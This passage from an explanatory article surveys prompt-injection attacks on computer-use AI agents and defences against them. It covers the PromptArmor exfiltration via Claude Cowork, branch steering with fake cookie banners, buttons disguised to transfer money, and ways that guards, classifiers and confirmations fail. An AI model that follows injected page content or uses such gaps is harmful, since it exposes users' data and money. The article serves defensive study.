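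Anthropic has reason to think its tests exaggerate the danger. Its attackers could practice on the exact scenarios and try up to 200 times, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every failure. But as Anthropic also points out, a single public web page can carry an attack to every agent that reads it. The attacker gets many attempts from one page and doesn't need to target anybody. As with CAPTCHAs, an attack is profitable when a success is worth more than *c*/*p*, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Reducing *p* from 31.5% to 3.7% makes each success about eight and a half times as expensive, which matters little if an attempt costs almost nothing.

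Attacks on finished products can also take routes that a test didn't include. VentureBeat describes how the security company PromptArmor attacked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The injected instructions led Claude to send private data through an Anthropic web address that the product's restrictions allowed. The attack worked with both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5. Willison objected to telling non-programmers to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", since they can't reasonably be expected to recognize them.

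Anthropic and OpenAI have strong evidence that training works against the attacks they can produce, but weaker evidence that it works against attacks from people who haven't taken part in their tests. Anthropic was still setting up a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attack the model directly, when it published the Opus 5 card. The exact rates will keep changing as newer models are released, such as Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 (reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

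For a user, the expected loss from an attack page is roughly

chance that the agent reaches the page × *p* × damage if the attack succeeds

Training reduces *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds. An agent that can empty a bank account may still be too dangerous at a *p* of 0.1%, while one that can only compare television prices may be acceptable at 5%. Requiring confirmation and limiting permissions reduce the damage an attack can do, even when the model has been fooled.

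## From 2025: Protections that do not depend on recognizing an attack

A deceived agent can do only what the software around it allows. Developers can protect users even when the agent fails to recognize a malicious notice, by deciding in advance which actions it may take and which sites it may contact. These limits work as well against a perfect imitation as against a crude pop-up. But they make agents slower or less capable, and some require the user to approve more actions.

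### A planner that never receives a screenshot

The strictest designs divide the agent between two models. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, did this by adapting CaMeL, a design for agents that work through text and structured tools. The first model, the planner, receives only the user's request and writes a program for the whole errand before anything appears on the screen. For the television errand, the program might be:

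1. Open the shop's website.
2. If a cookie banner is visible, click its "accept" button.
3. Search for televisions and sort them by price.
4. Read the name and price of the first one.
5. Report both to the user.

Ordinary software, called the interpreter, carries out these steps. When it needs information from the screen, such as the position of the "accept" button, it queries the second model, which examines the screenshot and returns an answer. The planner receives neither the screenshot nor the answer, so the notice beside the listings can't influence it.

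This guarantees control-flow integrity, which means every action that runs comes from the plan, under conditions the planner wrote. Even an attacker who completely controlled the second model couldn't add a step that deletes a document. But the guarantee doesn't cover the answers, so the second model could still report the wrong television.

The planner cannot see what appears during a task, so it has to anticipate what might. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for text-based tasks. Roughly half the steps were fallbacks that never ran.

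According to the paper, the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, the simulated desktop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the automatically scored tasks as an ordinary agent. Under the new design, it solved 62 of those 109 when it had five attempts at each, but only 31, or 28%, on a single attempt. Most users would get closer to 28%, since they would have no automatic scorer to pick out the successful attempt.

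### When the screen chooses the branch

An advertiser can exploit the second step of the television plan by drawing a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The second model may identify it as a real banner and output the position of its button. The interpreter then follows the plan and clicks the advertisement. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker adds no instruction and only influences which permitted branch runs.

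Neither of two extra checks stopped every attack. Comparing the answer with the page's code stopped the fake banner in one advertising format but not in another, where the advertisement's code also imitated a cookie banner. Having another model verify the answer did not stop attacks that altered pixels, even at settings that caused many false alarms.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) then measured the problem on 74 attacks. An ordinary agent fell for 67 of them and the divided design for 65. The divided design guarantees that no steps can be injected, but this gave almost no protection against an attacker who could use the steps already in the plan.

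Their own system, COBRA, sets limits on each branch before the agent opens any page. For example, it might allow the cookie branch to contact only the shop, and the ordering branch to send only one delivery address. Click coordinates such as (1440, 360) don't show what the click will do, so COBRA checks the destination and named fields of the web request it triggers. None of 199 attacks succeeded, and COBRA blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless runs.

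To be this precise, COBRA needs a description of what each kind of request does on a given site. Without one, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. In a test on copies of GitLab and Reddit, 14 of 19 attacks stayed on the same site and succeeded under that weaker rule, while none succeeded once COBRA had the descriptions. Site owners may not want to publish these descriptions, but the researchers' crawler produced complete ones for 18 of 25 website tasks.

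Prices are a particular problem for the television shopper because, if the checkout request contains only an item number, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement can imitate it. The planner also still works without seeing the screen. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 desktop tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% under COBRA, with up to five attempts in both cases.

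### Covering what strangers wrote

A planner can view a page directly if the software hides the dangerous parts. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) covers reviews, messages and advertisements with labeled blanks and lets the planner see everything else. Before each action, the planner writes a short program that fixes what information to get from a covered region and how it may use that information. If the user wants to copy a review into a product description, the review can supply the text to type but can't change which field the agent types in.

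On 400 website tasks, Secure-CUA succeeded 53.55% of the time, compared with 55.12% for an ordinary agent and 13.17% for Foerster and colleagues' design. Secure-CUA therefore largely avoids the loss of ability that made the earlier design impractical, but it took about three times as long as the ordinary agent.

The covers also protect the step that locates a button, because Secure-CUA looks for buttons only on the covered screenshot. In one of Choudhary and colleagues' attacks on the earlier design, the plan's instruction to upvote a post was correct, but text on the page made the second model return the position of another post's downvote button. The attack worked in four of five runs.

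Choudhary and colleagues tested Secure-CUA itself only on harmless tasks and rely on a proof for its security. The proof assumes that the software, using rules people wrote by hand, labels every region an attacker can write in as untrusted. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that needed 15 to 30 rules for each real site labeled. Its agent can ask about a masked region but normally gets back only a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, none of which can carry an instruction. No attack in the test succeeded, and tasks cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much as before.

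Both systems trust the website's owner. They would protect against a malicious review or advertisement in an honest shop, but if an attacker runs the shop, they treat the notice as part of the trusted page. A seller's false price would also get through, because it is still a valid number.

### The confused deputy

Branch steering is a case of an old problem in computer security. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had used its own authority on behalf of someone who lacked it. An agent signed in to its user's accounts can likewise use its access on behalf of whoever wrote the text on the page.

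Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, apply the term to an agent that is wrong about what it is clicking. If the agent intends to click one element but its coordinates belong to another, then

element at the coordinates ≠ element the agent perceived

and the agent authorizes something it never intended. It may have misjudged the position, or the screen may have changed since the screenshot. Compromised software can also alter the screenshot on its way to the model. In a demonstration, eight lines of code exchanged the pictures of two buttons on a security dashboard. The model clicked what looked like "Acknowledge Alert" and opened the dialog for resetting an administrator's credentials.

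Liu and colleagues' guard compares the small area around the click with stored pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. It separately compares the agent's written reason for the click with stored examples of acceptable and dangerous intentions. It blocks the click if either comparison indicates danger.

| Test | Target only | Reason only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clicks caught, out of 780 on real screenshots | 83.1% | not reported | 87.4% |
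| Correct clicks blocked, out of 260 on real screenshots | 11.2% | not reported | 11.2% |
| Dangerous uses of ordinary buttons caught, out of 10 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless uses of ordinary buttons blocked, out of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two checks catch different errors. A "Send" button looks the same whether the agent is sending a weekly report or stolen passwords, so only a check of the agent's reason can distinguish them. If the agent clicks the wrong button by accident, its reason is still fine, and the error is caught by checking the target.

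Blocking 11.2% of correct clicks would be a serious nuisance. If the errors are independent, a task of ten correct clicks has about a 70% chance of at least one wrongful block. The agent's stated reason is also weak evidence when the agent has been deceived, because an agent that mistakes a fake sign-in box for a real one will give a harmless reason for using it. The guard also still recognizes danger by its similarity to stored examples. When those examples came from a different kind of agent, the guard flagged every harmless instruction in one test.

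### The television errand, one limit at a time

The browser can identify the element under the pointer and where the link leads, so it is a more reliable source than a picture of the button for what a click will do. Developers can use this information, along with some simpler limits, to contain an agent after the notice has deceived it.

The simplest protection is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. An agent that compares televisions needs a browser but not the user's documents or command line, and it usually doesn't need the user's accounts. OpenAI recommends running its Atlas agent signed out whenever the task doesn't depend on an account. In that mode, according to Willison, the agent uses none of the browser's existing cookies and can't access the user's accounts without specific approval. It can compare prices and fill a basket as a guest,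 and the user can enter the card details.

The next limit is a list of sites the agent may contact. Google's Chrome divides them into sites the agent may only read and sites where it may also act, according to TechBriefly's *Google uses Gemini critic model to monitor Chrome agents* (2025). A separate model checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, without the web page that might have misled the agent. Google Cloud describes this model as partly inspired by CaMeL.

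The list of allowed sites helps only if the software checks the true address. The notices in AdaptiveVPI had ordinary buttons whose destinations didn't appear in the screenshot. The application can read the destination from the page's code, or intercept the request as it leaves the browser, and refuse any site that isn't on the list. It has to compare the full domain name, because an attacker can register one that begins with the shop's name, and it has to check again after every redirect. Nothing on the page should be able to add a site to the list.

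| Limit | Harm it prevents | What can still go wrong | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to files or the command line | The notice leads the agent to delete or upload a document | The agent misuses the browser | The agent can't save its comparison as a file |
| Signed-out browser | The agent reads email or spends money from a saved card | The agent picks the wrong television | No member prices or saved address, and probably more CAPTCHAs |
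| List of allowed sites, checked against true addresses | The agent types into a stranger's sign-in page or sends data to another server | An attack stays within the shop's own site | Some honest outside pages for sign-in or payment need approval |
| Confirmation before payment | The agent buys the wrong set | The user approves without reading | One interruption for each purchase |

None of these limits requires anyone to identify the notice as malicious, but they can't guarantee the right answer. An agent that relies on a false price will recommend the wrong television without breaking any rule, and only a user who compares prices will notice the error.

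### What the user is asked to approve

A confirmation request protects the user only if it describes what will happen. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 kinds of attack in *The Verifiable Action Card*. On one page, a button labeled "Save draft" transferred 5,000 to a stranger, and on another, a button labeled "Pay $20" sent 2,000.

With no confirmation, 78% of attacks succeeded. When the confirmation request repeated the page's label, 72% succeeded, because a reviewer who reads "Save draft" has no reason to object. The proposed confirmation card instead takes the recipient, amount and destination from the form the browser is about to submit. It appears in a part of the browser that web pages can't alter. Just before sending, the browser checks that the action still matches what the user approved. With the card, no attack succeeded, and agents completed 78% of legitimate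 tasks, compared with 80% without confirmation.

The reviewer in these tests was a simple rule that rejected every action marked as high risk, and real people do worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. The company also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

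This is approval fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the outcome than shoppers would about their bank balances, but smaller studies found similar behavior. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read such requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *The Verifiable Action Card* recorded an attempt at the harmful action in 76% of attack runs with the card. If users stopped only 13.6% of those attempts, about 66% of attacks would still succeed, even if the card were perfectly accurate.

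The content of approval requests matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that many requests showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people think about decisions they can understand. For the television errand, one request that gives the television's model, price and seller is likely to protect the user better than a request at every click.

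Anthropic has responded by asking users for approval less often. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews each action, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The evidence supports this change, but safety again depends on software recognizing danger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

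### Signed requests in place of puzzles

Websites have also begun to replace visual tests with evidence that doesn't depend on what a visitor can see. The leading proposal for agents is Web Bot Auth, which Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, wrote at Cloudflare and Google. The company behind an agent keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. For each request, the agent calculates

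signature = Sign(private key; destination, creation time, expiry time, key identifier)

and the website uses the public key to check it. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature. A copied signature stops working when it expires and doesn't work on another site. This is much stronger evidence than the name a program gives for itself, which any program can imitate.

Adoption is uneven. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Cloudflare began using the method to verify bots in July 2025, and Akamai, another large website security provider, also supports it. Google signs only part of its automated traffic, according to NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes*. A working group of the IETF, which develops internet standards, took over the draft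 in August 2026, so the details may still change.

The main objection is that a few companies could decide which agents get to use the web. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) predicts a two-tier web in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. Crawlbase, which has an interest in the outcome because it sells web-crawling services, points out that Cloudflare adopted signatures on the same day that it began blocking AI crawlers by default and testing a system for charging them. The concern is still reasonable, because a large company can easily register a key and build a reputation, while someone who runs an open model at home may have neither.

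Signatures can also affect privacy. If millions of users share one company's key, the signature reveals little about any of them. A key for each user or device would make misuse easier to trace, but it would also let websites link a person's visits.

### Genuine devices and real people

Device attestation verifies the visitor's hardware or software. A secure chip in a phone or computer helps its manufacturer confirm that the device is genuine, and the website receives a token as confirmation. Apple's devices have supported such tokens since 2022, without identifying the device to the website. Google proposed a similar system for browsers, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023 but dropped it that year after critics objected that websites could use it to block modified browsers and unapproved devices.

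Proof of personhood aims to show that a real and distinct person holds a credential, ideally without revealing who they are. An issuer checks a government document or a body scan and gives each person only one credential. The best-known example, World, scans people's irises and had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025. In 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans in the country. Proof of personhood raises privacy concerns, and it can also exclude people who have no suitable documents or live far from a scanner.

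Both methods avoid relying on puzzles that machine vision can learn to solve, but neither shows who is operating the browser at a given moment. An agent in its user's own browser runs on a genuine device, and a person can lend or sell a credential, much as people once solved CAPTCHAs for a tenth of a cent each.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Who may be shut out | Why a hijacked agent can pass |
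|---|---|---|---|
| Signed request | Someone with the company's key sent it | Small developers and people running their own agents | The company's software signs whatever the agent sends |
| Device attestation | The device or its software is genuine | Owners of old or modified devices | The agent runs on the user's real device |
| Proof of personhood | A distinct person obtained the credential | People without documents or unwilling to be scanned | The user has let the agent use the credential |

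If the television notice causes a signed agent to order the wrong set, the shop still receives a valid signature. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) warns that a verified agent may still do something the website's operator doesn't want. The signature also doesn't prove that a model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use the same identity.

A customer could give the shop more useful evidence by signing an authorization that states the type of television, a maximum price and an expiry date. The shop could then refuse an order for a more expensive television or a different product, even from a properly identified agent. An attacker could still steer the agent to a worse television within the price limit.
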